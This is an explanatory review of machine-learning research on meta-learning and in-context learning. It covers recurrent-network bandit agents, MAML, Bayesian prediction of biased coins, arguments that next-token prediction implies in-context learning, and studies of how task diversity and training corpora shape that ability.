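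Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, began with bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among levers, or arms, that each have an unknown chance of paying out. They trained an LSTM with 48 units on 20,000 episodes, each with a new pair of arms and 100 pulls. On new pairs, the network lost less reward to bad choices than two standard hand-designed methods, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal or close to it for this kind of problem. When they removed the reward from the inputs, performance fell to chance.

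"Learning to Reinforcement Learn" includes a bandit task that rewards an agent for giving up immediate reward for information. Of ten ordinary arms, one chosen at random pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. An eleventh arm pays at most 1, but its payout reveals which arm is best (0.2 means arm 2, for example). The agent has five pulls. If it tries the ordinary arms one by one until it finds the best and then stays with it, it earns 11 on average. If it pulls the eleventh arm first and then the best arm four times, it earns about 20.5. The trained LSTM always pulled the eleventh arm first, while Thompson sampling searched for the best arm directly.

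In another test, the payout probabilities changed quickly within some episodes and slowly within others. The LSTM's choices fitted a higher learning rate in the fast-changing episodes, where old results go out of date sooner. Its inputs did not include the type of episode, so it had to infer this from the rewards. The quadratic network of 2001 had also learned to vary how strongly it responded to new information, but its response varied with the step number.

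What the LSTM learned still depended on the family of tasks it had trained on. Wang and colleagues trained some agents on pairs of arms whose probabilities of reward always summed to one, so a bad result on one arm suggested that the other was more likely to give a reward. These agents did very well on new pairs of this type, but on pairs with unrelated probabilities they did worse than agents trained on those pairs.

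The team also recreated psychologist Harry Harlow's 1949 experiment with monkeys. The agent sees two unfamiliar pictures and must turn towards one of them. One picture is always worth 1 point and the other −1, and they swap sides at random. The first choice is a guess, but from the second trial onward the best agents always chose correctly, even with pictures from a set they had never seen. However, training was unreliable. With the best settings the team found, only 43% of runs with a two-layer LSTM and 26% with a single layer reached this level.

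*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used a GRU, a recurrent network similar to the LSTM but with fewer gates. With ten arms and 100 pulls, its average total reward was 83.5, compared with 82.8 for an approximation of the Gittins index and 49.9 for random choice. The GRU could beat the Gittins index because that method is designed for an endless series of pulls, while the GRU had learned to stop exploring before the pulls ran out. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the GRU did worse than the Gittins approximation, averaging 438.9 compared with 463.7.

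Duan and colleagues tested whether the network or its training caused this gap. They trained a network of the same design to imitate the Gittins method's choices, and it matched the Gittins method on new problems. The GRU could therefore represent a better strategy than the one it learned by reinforcement learning. This matters for the claim that any general-purpose sequence network can learn in context, because a poor result from an architecture may only mean that the outer loop didn't find good weights.

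The GRU agent was also tested in random mazes, with two attempts at each. It took 52 steps on average to reach the target on the first attempt and 39 on the second, so it usually remembered where the target was, although it sometimes forgot and searched again. SNAIL improved from 50 steps to 35. In mazes larger than any in training, SNAIL improved from 141 steps to 106 and the GRU agent from 180 to about 151.

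Mishra and colleagues tested a version of SNAIL that kept attention but removed the convolutions, which they describe as equivalent to a transformer. It did no better than random choice on bandits, a reinforcement-learning task. They suspected that attention has difficulty comparing neighbouring steps. GPT-3 later showed that transformers can learn in context, so the failure was presumably due to something narrower, such as the small network or the way they trained it.

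*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (OpenAI, 2019) applied the idea to a physical robot. A conventional program chose the moves, and an LSTM controlled the fingers. OpenAI trained the LSTM entirely in simulation, varying the size of the cube, the friction and many other properties between runs. The ranges widened as the network improved. With its weights frozen, the LSTM manipulated a real cube, and it kept working when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand or tied two of its fingers together. In simulation, they also erased the LSTM's state partway through a run. The LSTM became slower and then recovered, which suggests that the state held useful information about how that particular hand and cube behaved.

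### Changing the weights instead

The best-known alternative from these years is MAML, which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017. A single step of gradient descent in its inner loop changes the weights to

$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the network's starting weights, $L$ is the loss on the new task's examples and $\eta$ is the step size. The outer loop looks for starting weights from which one or a few such steps lead to good predictions on further examples of the task. Training thus chooses only the starting point and not the learning rule.

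A learned rule can take advantage of what the tasks have in common. On bandits with ten arms and 100 pulls, MAML scored 70.1, while SNAIL and the GRU both scored 83.5. Mishra and colleagues also compared the methods on simulated animals that had to discover which way to run, or how fast. MAML used at least 20 practice runs of 200 steps for its first update, while SNAIL and an LSTM adapted within the first few steps of their first run. But this family of tasks is very narrow, with only two possible directions, and Mishra and colleagues say the best strategy here is closer to identifying the task than to real reinforcement learning.

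### Where the plain LSTM fails

After 2016, work on few-shot image classification largely moved away from plain LSTMs. Huisman, Moerland and colleagues returned to them in *Are LSTMs Good Few-Shot Learners?* (2023). They noted that Santoro and colleagues had not reported how they tuned their LSTM or how many layers it had, so the comparison might have been unfair. Huisman and colleagues tuned their own LSTM and compared it with MAML on sine waves and images.

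In the sine-wave task, the network receives a few points on a wave with unknown height and phase and has to predict other points on it. A network that always answered 0 would have a mean squared error of about 4.25. The last column of the table shows OP-LSTM, a redesign the team proposed.

| Task | Examples | LSTM | MAML | OP-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves (error, lower is better) | 5 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
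| | 10 | 0.01 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| | 20 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Omniglot (accuracy, %) | 1 per class | 72.6 | 84.1 | 84.3 |
| | 5 per class | 84.8 | 93.5 | 91.8 |
| mini-ImageNet (accuracy, %) | 1 per class | 20.2 | 48.6 | 51.9 |
| | 5 per class | 19.4 | 63.0 | 67.9 |

Given five points on a sine wave, the LSTM had less than a quarter of MAML's error. It did clearly worse than MAML on Omniglot, and on mini-ImageNet it did no better than guessing among five classes. The LSTM wasn't too small, since it had 56 million parameters on mini-ImageNet and MAML had 121,000. Mishra and colleagues had also failed to train an LSTM on mini-ImageNet, so the problem isn't limited to one group's code.

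Huisman and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that an LSTM's final state depends on the order of its inputs, so the LSTM has to learn to ignore the order of the examples, which is irrelevant in these tasks. They avoided this by having the LSTM process each example separately from the same starting state and then averaging the resulting states. All the LSTM results in the table come from this version. When the LSTM read the Omniglot examples in sequence, it performed much worse, and some training runs never did better than chance.

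The other suggested cause is that the same state has to represent the current image and carry what the network has learned from the examples. A simple representation may be best for the image while learning from examples needs complicated processing, and it is difficult to train one set of layers to do both. OP-LSTM separates the two jobs by using one network to process the images and an LSTM to compute changes to that network's weights from its predictions and the right answers. This raised accuracy on mini-ImageNet from chance to 51.9% with one example per class. The result supports the suggested cause, but the redesign changed several things at once, so the gain may have another cause. OP-LSTM also learns from the examples by changing weights, much as Schmidhuber's slow network did in 1991.

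Wang and colleagues' LSTMs had learned about unfamiliar photographs from a single trial, but their task was easier. The same two pictures came back in every trial, so the agent only had to recognise a picture it had already seen. In mini-ImageNet, the network has to recognise a different photograph of the same kind of object and keep five classes apart instead of two. Huisman and colleagues believe that an LSTM could in theory learn any learning algorithm, and they blame the failure on the difficulty of finding the right weights. Their evidence fits this view, but each training run lasted at most two days on a single graphics card, so it doesn't show what an LSTM would do with far more training.

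### Episodes built by hand

Prompting a language model is much like these tests, since the weights are frozen and the input contains solved examples. Naming an unfamiliar character with a random string such as "ecdba" is rather like using the invented word "Gigamuru" in GPT-3's prompt.

The training was very different from training on internet text because people designed every episode. They decided where one task ended and the next began, usually cleared the network's memory in between, and made sure feedback arrived on schedule. In the character experiments, they also reshuffled the labels.

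Santoro and colleagues published *Meta-Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* at ICML, a machine-learning conference. One referee called the tasks somewhat artificial and the complete reshuffling of labels between episodes extreme, and expected labels in a realistic setting to stay partly similar from one episode to the next. Ordinary text is like that, since the word "dog" means much the same thing in most documents. A language model can therefore store the word's meaning in its weights and doesn't have to learn it again from each context.

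## Does next-token prediction have the form of metalearning?

Next-token prediction has the form of metalearning with delayed feedback, and the mathematics is fairly simple. If documents differ from one another, and the start of a document contains clues about the rest, then a model must learn from each document as it reads to predict text as well as possible. But the mathematics doesn't guarantee that a real network will come close to the best possible predictions, or that it will learn tasks unlike those in its training text.

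### The argument step by step

Irie and Lake, like Irie and Gershman, start from the way a language model receives text. Suppose a web page lists the days of the week with their French translations, as in "Monday: lundi, Tuesday: mardi". If each word is one token, the model has to predict "lundi" after "Monday:", and "lundi" then becomes its next input. Each token is therefore a target first and an input one step later. The 2001 LSTM used the same delayed format.

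Irie and Gershman describe conventional machine learning as a setup in which the network receives only inputs, and a separate training algorithm compares its outputs with the right answers. A language model also receives the right answers as input, so it can keep using them after training ends.

We can treat each document as an episode. One page lists the days of the week in French, another in Spanish and a third in German, so the right continuation of "Tuesday:" depends on the page. Irie and Lake point out that people usually have to construct the episodes for metalearning, but that language models may be an exception because they rely on "implicit episodes of experience" in text.

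Finally, the training loss rewards fast learning. Suppose the model has already learned the translations and the three languages are equally common. Before the first translation, its best prediction gives each language a probability of 1/3, for a loss of $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. (One bit is the loss on a token to which the model gave a probability of 1/2.) After "lundi" arrives, the model can predict the other six translations with almost no loss. A model that did not use the context would lose 1.58 bits on each of the seven days, about 11 bits in total, and one that needed five translations to identify the language would lose about 8. Training minimises the total loss, so it favours a model that uses each answer as soon as it arrives. Irie and Lake describe this as the essence of few-shot learning.

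Irie and Lake suggest that text rewards other abilities in the same way. A passage that introduces a new concept and then uses it in an unfamiliar combination rewards a model for combining concepts correctly. A topic that comes back later in the same context rewards the model for remembering it, and textbooks provide practice in step-by-step reasoning. These suggestions are plausible, but Irie and Lake don't test them.

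### Learning the bias of a coin

The model in the weekday example only had to identify a language it knew. Suppose instead that each document records tosses of its own coin, whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The model now has to estimate something new, the coin's chance of heads. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) uses coins like these as a minimal model of text from many different sources.

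Bayes' rule gives the best possible prediction. After $n$ tosses with $h$ heads, each possible bias $q$ counts in proportion to the probability it gave to those tosses, which is $q^h(1-q)^{n-h}$. The weighted average of all the biases is the probability that the next toss is heads:

$$p_n=\frac{\int_0^1 q^{h+1}(1-q)^{n-h}\,dq}{\int_0^1 q^{h}(1-q)^{n-h}\,dq}=\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

If $x$ is 1 when the next toss is heads and 0 when it is tails, that toss changes the prediction by

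$$p_{n+1}-p_n=\frac{x-p_n}{n+3}$$

The numerator $x-p_n$ is the prediction error. The best predictor therefore corrects a fraction of its error after every toss, and the fraction shrinks as the evidence grows. The quadratic network of 2001 had a signal that shrank similarly. For a coin that lands heads, heads, tails, heads, the predictions are as follows.

| Toss | Predicted chance of heads | Result | Error | Fraction corrected | Loss (bits) |
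|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | heads | +1/2 | 1/3 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2/3 | heads | +1/3 | 1/4 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3/4 | tails | −3/4 | 1/5 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 3/5 | heads | +2/5 | 1/6 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 2/3 | | | | |

A network with frozen weights could do all of this, because it needs only the two counts, $n$ and $h$. A recurrent network could keep them in its state, and a transformer could recompute them from the earlier tokens.

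The loss in a single record jumps around, but its average over all coins falls steadily. After $n$ tosses, every number of heads from 0 to $n$ is equally likely, so the expected loss on the next toss is

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n}B\!\left(\frac{k+1}{n+2}\right),\qquad B(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

This comes to 1 bit for the first toss, 0.918 for the second, 0.874 for the third and 0.777 for the eleventh. The limit is 0.721 bits, the average loss for someone who knew the bias of every coin. In long records, doubling the number of tosses halves the gap to this limit.

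Learning improves predictions on average but makes them worse for some coins. If the coin is fair, the expected loss rises from 1 bit to 1.085 on the second toss and 1.104 on the third, because the early tosses can make it look biased. The loss then slowly returns toward 1. Riechers and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they trained transformers on many coins and tested them on a fair one. A model's performance on one task therefore depends on which other tasks it was trained on.

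### The total loss as a code length

The total loss of a sequence is also roughly the number of bits needed to send it to a receiver who has the same model, because an efficient code uses about $-\log_2 p$ bits for an event of probability $p$. In *prequential coding*, the sender encodes each item with a model trained only on the items before it, then trains the model on that item too. The receiver can repeat the same training after decoding each item, so the sender never has to transmit the model.

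Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, write the length of this code for a dataset $D$ of $N$ items as

$$L(D;T)=\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}-\log_2 p_{\theta_i}(d_{i+1}),\qquad \theta_i=T(d_1,\dots,d_i)$$

Here $T$ is the learning algorithm, and $\theta_i$ is the model it produces from the first $i$ items. In a language model, the frozen weights define $T$, and the activations after $i$ tokens take the place of $\theta_i$. The sum is then exactly the next-token loss. Training on many documents is therefore a search for a learning algorithm that compresses those documents well, which makes it an outer loop.

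Suppose ten tosses of the coin include nine heads. The best predictor from the last section encodes them in 6.8 bits, whatever their order. A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 1/2 needs 10 bits, and one set to 0.9 from the start needs 4.7. The first predictor needs 2.1 more bits than the third because it has to learn the bias from the tosses.

Elmoznino and colleagues tested whether it matters that the model predicts *new* data. They trained one transformer to predict the answers to new inputs, as usual, and a second to predict the answer to an input already in its context. To stop the second from looking up the answer, they made both transformers first compress the context into a short list of numbers. The tasks included noisy linear functions, sums of sine waves and the code-breaking game Mastermind.

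On new tasks with few examples, the transformer trained on new inputs predicted much better than the one trained on old inputs. With many examples, they did equally well. Given 15 noisy points, the transformer trained on old inputs fitted a curve that followed the noise. In another test, a model trained only on its predictions in the second half of each sequence had a higher total loss than one trained on the whole sequence. This is good evidence for the last step of Irie and Lake's argument, because the training loss rewards fast learning only if it includes early predictions.

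### Documents from unknown sources

The same reasoning works for any kind of source. Let $\theta$ stand for everything hidden that shapes a document, such as its topic or author. Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, write the ideal prediction as

$$p(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\int p(x_t\mid x_{<t},\theta)\;p(\theta\mid x_{<t})\,d\theta$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text so far. Each possible source makes its own prediction, and the ideal predictor weights it by how probable that source is given the text. The training loss never mentions $\theta$. But as *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) explains, a network that minimises its prediction error over a distribution of tasks has to infer the task implicitly.

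Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*, explicitly treat each training document as a separate task. For $M$ documents of $T$ tokens each, they prove that the average loss per token of the best predictor is

$$\underbrace{\frac{H(\text{text}\mid\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M)}{MT}}_{\text{irreducible}}+\underbrace{\frac{I(\text{text};\psi)}{MT}}_{\text{across documents}}+\underbrace{\frac{I(D;\theta\mid\psi)}{T}}_{\text{within a document}}$$

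The irreducible loss would remain even if the predictor knew every source. The across-document loss comes from having to learn $\psi$, what the documents have in common, such as grammar. It becomes very small when there is a lot of training text. The within-document loss comes from having to learn what is particular to one document $D$, and only a longer document can reduce it. The across-document and within-document losses correspond to the outer and inner loops, respectively.

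If each document of $T$ tokens comes from one of $N$ known sources, the within-document loss is at most $\log(N)/T$ per token. In the weekday example, $N$ was 3 and this loss totaled $\log_2 3$ bits. Even with a million sources, the total is at most 20 bits, or 0.2 bits per token over 100 tokens. Jeon and colleagues offer this as an explanation of how a few examples in the prompt can be enough when training has already taught the model most of what it needs.

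The argument so far concerns an ideal predictor, but real networks sometimes come very close to it. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) reports that recurrent networks trained on simple prediction and decision problems became virtually indistinguishable from the ideal. The experimenters reset the networks' memory at the start of each episode, but no such reset happens when a web page changes subject halfway through. In the 2023 study of non-stationary distributions, the source changed at unmarked points within a sequence, and transformers, LSTMs and plain recurrent networks still learned to approximate the best known predictors.

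Gagnon and colleagues got less encouraging results when they trained transformers of four sizes on 200-symbol sequences from a larger family of about 12,000 sources. Each source was a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and produces symbols that depend on the state. The transformers' predictions matched the exact ideal predictions at the very start of a sequence, became noticeably worse for a while, and improved again once the sequence had narrowed down the possible sources. Larger models did better, but the early gap remained at every size, and extra training on short sequences didn't help. A transformer may therefore be furthest from the ideal when it has only a little evidence, as it does after the first few examples in a prompt.

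### Is in-context learning inevitable?

Riechers and colleagues go further than calling in-context learning unsurprising. They call it "a mathematically inevitable consequence" of success at next-token prediction. Their proof is short. No predictor can have an expected loss at position $\ell$ below the entropy

$$h_\ell=H(X_\ell\mid X_1,\dots,X_{\ell-1})$$

which is the uncertainty about that token that remains for someone who knows the earlier tokens and exactly how the text is generated. The total loss is the sum of the losses at all positions, so a model can only minimise it by reaching this limit at every one of them.

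Now suppose the process is stationary, which means that its statistics are the same at every position. Then

$$h_{\ell+1}=H(X_{\ell+1}\mid X_1,\dots,X_\ell)\;\le\;H(X_{\ell+1}\mid X_2,\dots,X_\ell)=h_\ell$$

The inequality holds because knowing one more token can't increase the average uncertainty, and the last equality holds because shifting a stationary process by one position doesn't change its probabilities. A perfectly trained model's average loss therefore never rises as the context gets longer, and it falls whenever the extra token adds information about the token being predicted.

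Riechers and colleagues then trained small transformers on artificial processes for which they could calculate $h_\ell$ exactly. During training, the loss at each position converged to the calculated curve. For a process that never produces two 1s in a row, the loss dropped after the first token and then stayed level. For a process whose 1s always come in runs of even length, the loss kept falling, but more and more slowly. In the coin experiments, the transformers fitted the first few positions only if every sequence began with a special start token.

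Another experiment used sequences closer to language, in which a name recurred with filler words in between. The name was always "Mr. Dursley" in half the sequences and always "Mr. Wonka" in the other half. The trained transformer's predictions of the name were uncertain the first time and confident once the name had appeared. A GRU with two layers of 16 units reached nearly the same loss at every position. The proof makes no assumptions about architecture, so it implies similar results for any network that trains well.

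However, Riechers and colleagues call in-context learning "inevitable" in its broadest sense, which they measure by falling loss along the context. When a process never produces two 1s in a row, the loss falls because the last token limits what can come next, and few people would call that learning a task. The coins are a better example because the model has to estimate a number that differs between sequences and use it to predict the rest of the sequence.

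### Testing the argument

The form of the training task isn't sufficient for in-context learning. Riechers and colleagues also trained a transformer on a single biased coin, with the same bias in every sequence, and its loss stayed flat along the context. Each toss was still first a target and then an input, but the weights could store the bias, and once the bias is known, earlier tosses contain no information about later ones. If each sequence uses a coin with its own bias, earlier tosses become useful, even though the format is the same. Next-token prediction therefore rewards learning from context only if the documents provide something to learn.

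Next-token prediction can have the form of metalearning even though a language model, like the 2001 networks, receives the right answer but not the error in its prediction. With frozen weights, the earlier tokens fully determine the earlier prediction, so a network that retains enough information about them can recompute it. The network may not need the error at all. The formula $(h+1)/(n+2)$ gives the best prediction for the coin from the counts alone, although its changes from toss to toss look exactly like error correction. The form of the task therefore does not determine which procedure the model uses internally.

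The objection is stronger when a model generates its own text, because the next token it receives is one it produced, which may be wrong. The examples in a few-shot prompt include correct answers, but after the last question the model gets no more feedback unless the user provides some.

Text, unlike the data in the image experiments, also doesn't mark which tokens are inputs and which are targets. Santoro and colleagues trained their networks to predict only the labels, not the drawings, whereas a language model has to predict the questions as well as the answers. In the word-repair prompt from 2020, for example, half of each line consisted of letters with random punctuation between them, and a model can't learn to predict random punctuation. Prequential coding doesn't need a distinction between inputs and targets, because any token that becomes easier to predict shortens the code.

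But mixing inputs and targets can make the reward for learning from context very small. Suppose a model's loss averages 3 bits per token on a page of 1,000 tokens, and the page introduces an invented word that appears five more times. If learning the word lowers the loss by 2 bits each time, the total falls by 10 bits out of 3,000, or about 0.3%. Training on a huge amount of text could still teach a model to make such a small gain. The form of next-token prediction shows that training pushes a model toward learning from context, but not how much text or how large a model that requires.

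Text isn't exactly stationary either. A web page might open with a standard legal notice and continue with a list of phone numbers, and even the best predictor's loss would then rise along the page. A weaker result holds for any text, namely that knowing more of the earlier text never makes the best possible prediction of a given token worse on average.

The most serious limitation, which Riechers and colleagues acknowledge, is that the proof covers only sequences like those in training. Suppose a model has learned to predict tosses of biased coins optimally, and then receives a sequence that strictly alternates between heads and tails. A person would notice the pattern within a dozen tosses, but after 100 tosses the model still predicts heads with probability 51/102, or exactly 1/2. It learned from its training data that tosses of a coin are independent, so the only thing it can learn from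 a new sequence is the coin's bias. Its loss would stay at about one bit per toss for as long as the pattern continued.

A real network could generalise better or worse than this ideal predictor, and the proof doesn't show which. Irie and Lake accept the same limit for metalearning in general. They expect a model trained on some kinds of multi-step problems to fail on very different kinds, and suggest that training larger models on more varied problems may help.

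Elmoznino and colleagues looked for this limit in GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, using the game Mastermind. In their version, the hidden code has eight digits from 1 to 6, and each guess is scored with two numbers, which are how many digits are right and in the right place, and how many have the right value regardless of place. They gave GPT-4 a description of the task and a series of guesses with their scores, and measured how well it predicted the score of a new guess. It did much worse than a small transformer trained on Mastermind, and even worse than a simple baseline that ignored the new guess and predicted each score according to how often it had appeared so far. Models have improved so much since GPT-4 that this result is weak evidence about what they can do today, but it does show that next-token prediction on a vast amount of text doesn't guarantee success on every new task.

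The proof also assumes that training finds a model with close to the lowest possible loss. Elmoznino and colleagues trained several architectures on the same next-token objective, with quite different results. An ordinary transformer was the only one that did well on Mastermind, while the state-space model Mamba beat it on sequences from hidden Markov models. Given many Mastermind examples, a small network trained on them from scratch by gradient descent did better than the transformer, which learned from them in context. A transformer makes one pass over the examples, whereas gradient descent can go over them as often as necessary. The best possible predictor is the same for every architecture, but how close a network gets to it depends on its design, size and training.

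## Does the training text supply the tasks, and must it be text?

Ordinary text rarely looks like a few-shot prompt, but it contains many looser patterns in which one phrase helps to predict a later one. When researchers replaced the ends of such phrases in training text with random tokens, small language models lost about half of their few-shot accuracy. Other kinds of data can also provide this practice. A model trained on DNA gets better at unfamiliar tasks when its prompt contains more examples.

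### Rare words and changing meanings

Chan and colleagues looked for features of language that might reward learning from context. One is burstiness. The word "glacier" is rare in English overall, but an article that uses it once will probably use it again. Another is the large number of rare words, which a network has few chances to learn in its weights. Many words also have several meanings but usually keep one meaning throughout a document, as "bank" does in an article about rivers.

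The team tested these features with their sequences of eight labelled characters and a ninth for the network to label. Santoro and colleagues had reshuffled the labels for every episode, but here each character normally kept its label throughout training, so a network could do well by memorising the labels. In a bursty sequence, the ninth character had already appeared three times among the eight examples, so the network could also find the label in the context. A second character also appeared three times, so that giving the most common label wouldn't work. In the other sequences, the eight examples were chosen at random from about 1,600 characters and would include the ninth character only about once in 200 sequences.

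Transformers trained on a larger share of bursty sequences were better at labelling unfamiliar characters from context but worse at remembering the labels of familiar ones. With 90% bursty sequences, in-context learning also improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again when the team rotated and flipped the originals to make 12,800. Neither burstiness nor a large number of characters was enough on its own.

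In-context learning also grew stronger when each character had several possible labels, but only one per sequence, and when the training data used drawings of each character by twenty people instead of a single drawing. The effect of the varied drawings surprised the team because they make the task harder, but they interfered with memorising more than with using the context. These results partly address the referee's objection that completely reshuffling the labels was extreme, since transformers learned to use the context even when each character always kept the same label.

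In these experiments, no transformer was good at both kinds of learning, whereas large language models are. Word frequencies might explain the difference. They roughly follow Zipf's law, which gives the word with frequency rank $r$ the probability

$$p(r)\propto\frac{1}{r^{\alpha}}$$

with $\alpha$ close to 1 in many languages. Chan's team chose characters according to this law and varied $\alpha$. At 0, all 12,800 characters were equally common, and the transformers learned only from context. At high values, a few characters dominated the data, and in-context learning disappeared. At 1, the transformers both used the context and remembered the most common characters. The ten most common characters then make up about 29% of the draws, which is often enough to memorise them, while thousands of others remain rare.

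The agreement with natural language may be a coincidence, and the team warns that the best value could depend on the training set-up. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of sequences in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* and found that even at a value of 1, both in-context and in-weight learning remained suboptimal. The network also mattered. A 12-layer transformer learned better from context than a 4-layer one, and a richer encoding of each image almost eliminated in-context learning, presumably because memorising became easier. Chen, Wang and colleagues had a reason to look for weaknesses in the standard transformer, since they were proposing a new architecture to replace it.

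The training also differed from language modelling in that the network predicted only the ninth label in each sequence. Every sequence posed the same task, to find a matching character and copy its label. The experiments therefore show which data lead a transformer (though not the recurrent networks the team tried) to use its context, but not how a transformer could learn many different tasks.

### How many tasks does it take?

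Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of training tasks directly. In each task, the transformer has to predict a number from eight others:

$$y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_8x_8+\text{noise}$$

The eight coefficients define the task, and each sequence contains up to 16 examples. The team drew a fixed pool of tasks at random, trained the transformer only on sequences from the pool, and tested it on tasks with new coefficients.

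The best predictor for the training data averages the predictions of every task in the pool, giving more weight to tasks that fit the examples better. For new tasks, the best method is ridge regression, which estimates the coefficients from the examples and ignores the pool. Suppose there is one input instead of eight, and the pool contains only "the answer equals the input" and "the answer is minus the input". The new task is to multiply the input by 0.2. After ten examples with input 1 and answer 0.2, the pool predictor gives almost all the weight to the first rule, which fits better than the second though neither fits well. For another input of 1, it therefore predicts almost exactly 1. With the noise level used in the experiment, ridge regression predicts $2/10.25$, or about 0.195.

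With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the transformer behaved like the pool predictor, doing as well as possible on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks it improved on new ones, and with 32,768 it practically matched ridge regression. Even at that size, it had trained on about 3,900 sequences from each task in the pool without specialising in them.

When the pool held fewer tasks than a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, further training on the same pool moved the transformer towards the pool predictor and made it worse at new tasks. Above the threshold, further training moved it towards ridge regression. A larger dataset can therefore weaken in-context learning if it contains no additional tasks.

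The proof that next-token prediction rewards learning from context covers only sequences like those in training. Here a real transformer generalised better than the ideal predictor for its training data, though its training loss was slightly higher. Raventós and colleagues suspect that something in the training process favours the more general solution. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold. Adding layers to a small transformer raised it, perhaps because the transformer could then memorise more of the pool. Training small transformers four times as long didn't move the threshold, so unfinished training alone doesn't explain the result.

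However, the "new" tasks in this experiment differ from the old ones only in their coefficients, like the new quadratics of 2001. The team also points out that it isn't clear how to divide a web corpus into tasks and count them, so we can't say whether GPT-3's training text was above or below such a threshold.

The kind of variety matters as well as the amount. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, studied linear regression in a simplified transformer whose error they could calculate. Some coefficients in their tasks tend to be large and others small. In predicting house prices, for example, floor area might matter a lot in most cities and the age of the house hardly anywhere. The error is approximately

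$$e_{\text{scalar}}+\langle C_{\text{test}},\mathcal K\rangle$$

where $C_{\text{test}}$ describes how the test tasks vary and the matrix $\mathcal K$ depends mainly on how the training tasks vary. The first term doesn't depend on which coefficients are large. The second is large when the test tasks rely on something that rarely mattered in training, such as age.

Adding more distinct training tasks lowers the error if the test tasks match the training tasks well, but can raise it if the match is poor. The error probably rises because a model trained on more cities learns more firmly to ignore age, which is a mistake in a city where age matters. Letey and colleagues found that their measure of the match also predicts the errors of ordinary transformers, though again only on linear regression.

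### Which texts work

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, compared real texts by training versions of HyperCLOVA, a Korean counterpart of GPT-3, on different parts of its corpus. The models in the table had 1.3 billion parameters. Each processed about 150 billion tokens in training, so those with a smaller corpus went through it more than once.

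The table shows how well the models classified film reviews as positive or negative and news headlines into seven topics, with no examples and with 70. The difference between the two scores measures in-context learning better than the 70-example score alone, because it leaves out what a model could do without examples. The sentiment score is percent accuracy, and always giving the most common answer scores 50. The headline score is F1, which combines precision and recall on a 100-point scale, and the same strategy scores 8.

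| Training text | Tokens (billions) | Sentiment, no examples | Sentiment, 70 examples | Headlines, no examples | Headlines, 70 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 150 | 62 | 85 | 43 | 60 |
| Blogs | 150 | 75 | 84 | 49 | 61 |
| Online communities | 83 | 69 | 58 | 38 | 11 |
| News | 73 | 55 | 51 | 48 | 14 |
| Questions and answers | 27 | 65 | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Communities, questions and answers | 110 | 59 | 76 | 45 | 57 |
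| Communities and news | 150 | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 |

The news model classified headlines fairly well without examples, but its score fell from 48 to 14 when the prompt contained 70 examples. Training on text related to the task had evidently helped with the task itself but not with learning from examples.

The model trained only on online communities and the one trained only on questions and answers also did worse with examples than without. A model trained on both sources did better with examples. Shin and colleagues suggest that mixing sources works because predicting the mixed text involves a wider range of tasks. But mixing doesn't always help, since the model trained on communities and news still did worse with examples.

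The source of the text could matter more than the amount. Given examples, a model trained on only 6 billion tokens from all the sources scored 75 on sentiment and 30 on headlines. The model trained on 150 billion tokens from communities and news scored 54 and 8. More text from a single source did help, since halving the blog corpus from 54 to 27 billion tokens lowered the few-shot headline score from 58 to 48.

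Average loss did not reliably predict which models would learn from examples. Among the single-source models, the communities model had the second-lowest loss on a mixed sample of text, behind the blog model, yet examples made it worse at both tasks. The team did not identify what the blogs contain that the news articles lack.

### Parallel phrases

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, proposed a more specific source of practice, the parallel structure, which is a pair of phrases in the same stretch of text that follow a similar template. In one of their examples, a medical text has "mortality rates again in 2015" and later "Infant mortality in 2013". A model can use the first phrase to predict that the second will also end in a year, so the first phrase works like a solved example, although nobody wrote the text as a prompt.

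To find such pairs automatically, the team checked whether training on one phrase improves the prediction of the other. They took a small GPT-2 and trained it for one step of gradient descent on the last token of the first phrase. The strength of the pair depends on the probability that the model gives to the last token of the second phrase before and after this step:

$$\text{strength}=\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

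For example, if the step raises the last token's probability from 0.1 to 0.2, the strength is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. To save computation, the team trained on 128 phrases at a time, so the method locates the helpful phrase only roughly. The phrases in the strongest pairs were 343 tokens apart on average. Some pairs were exact repetitions, and others, such as basketball players followed by their positions, required knowledge.

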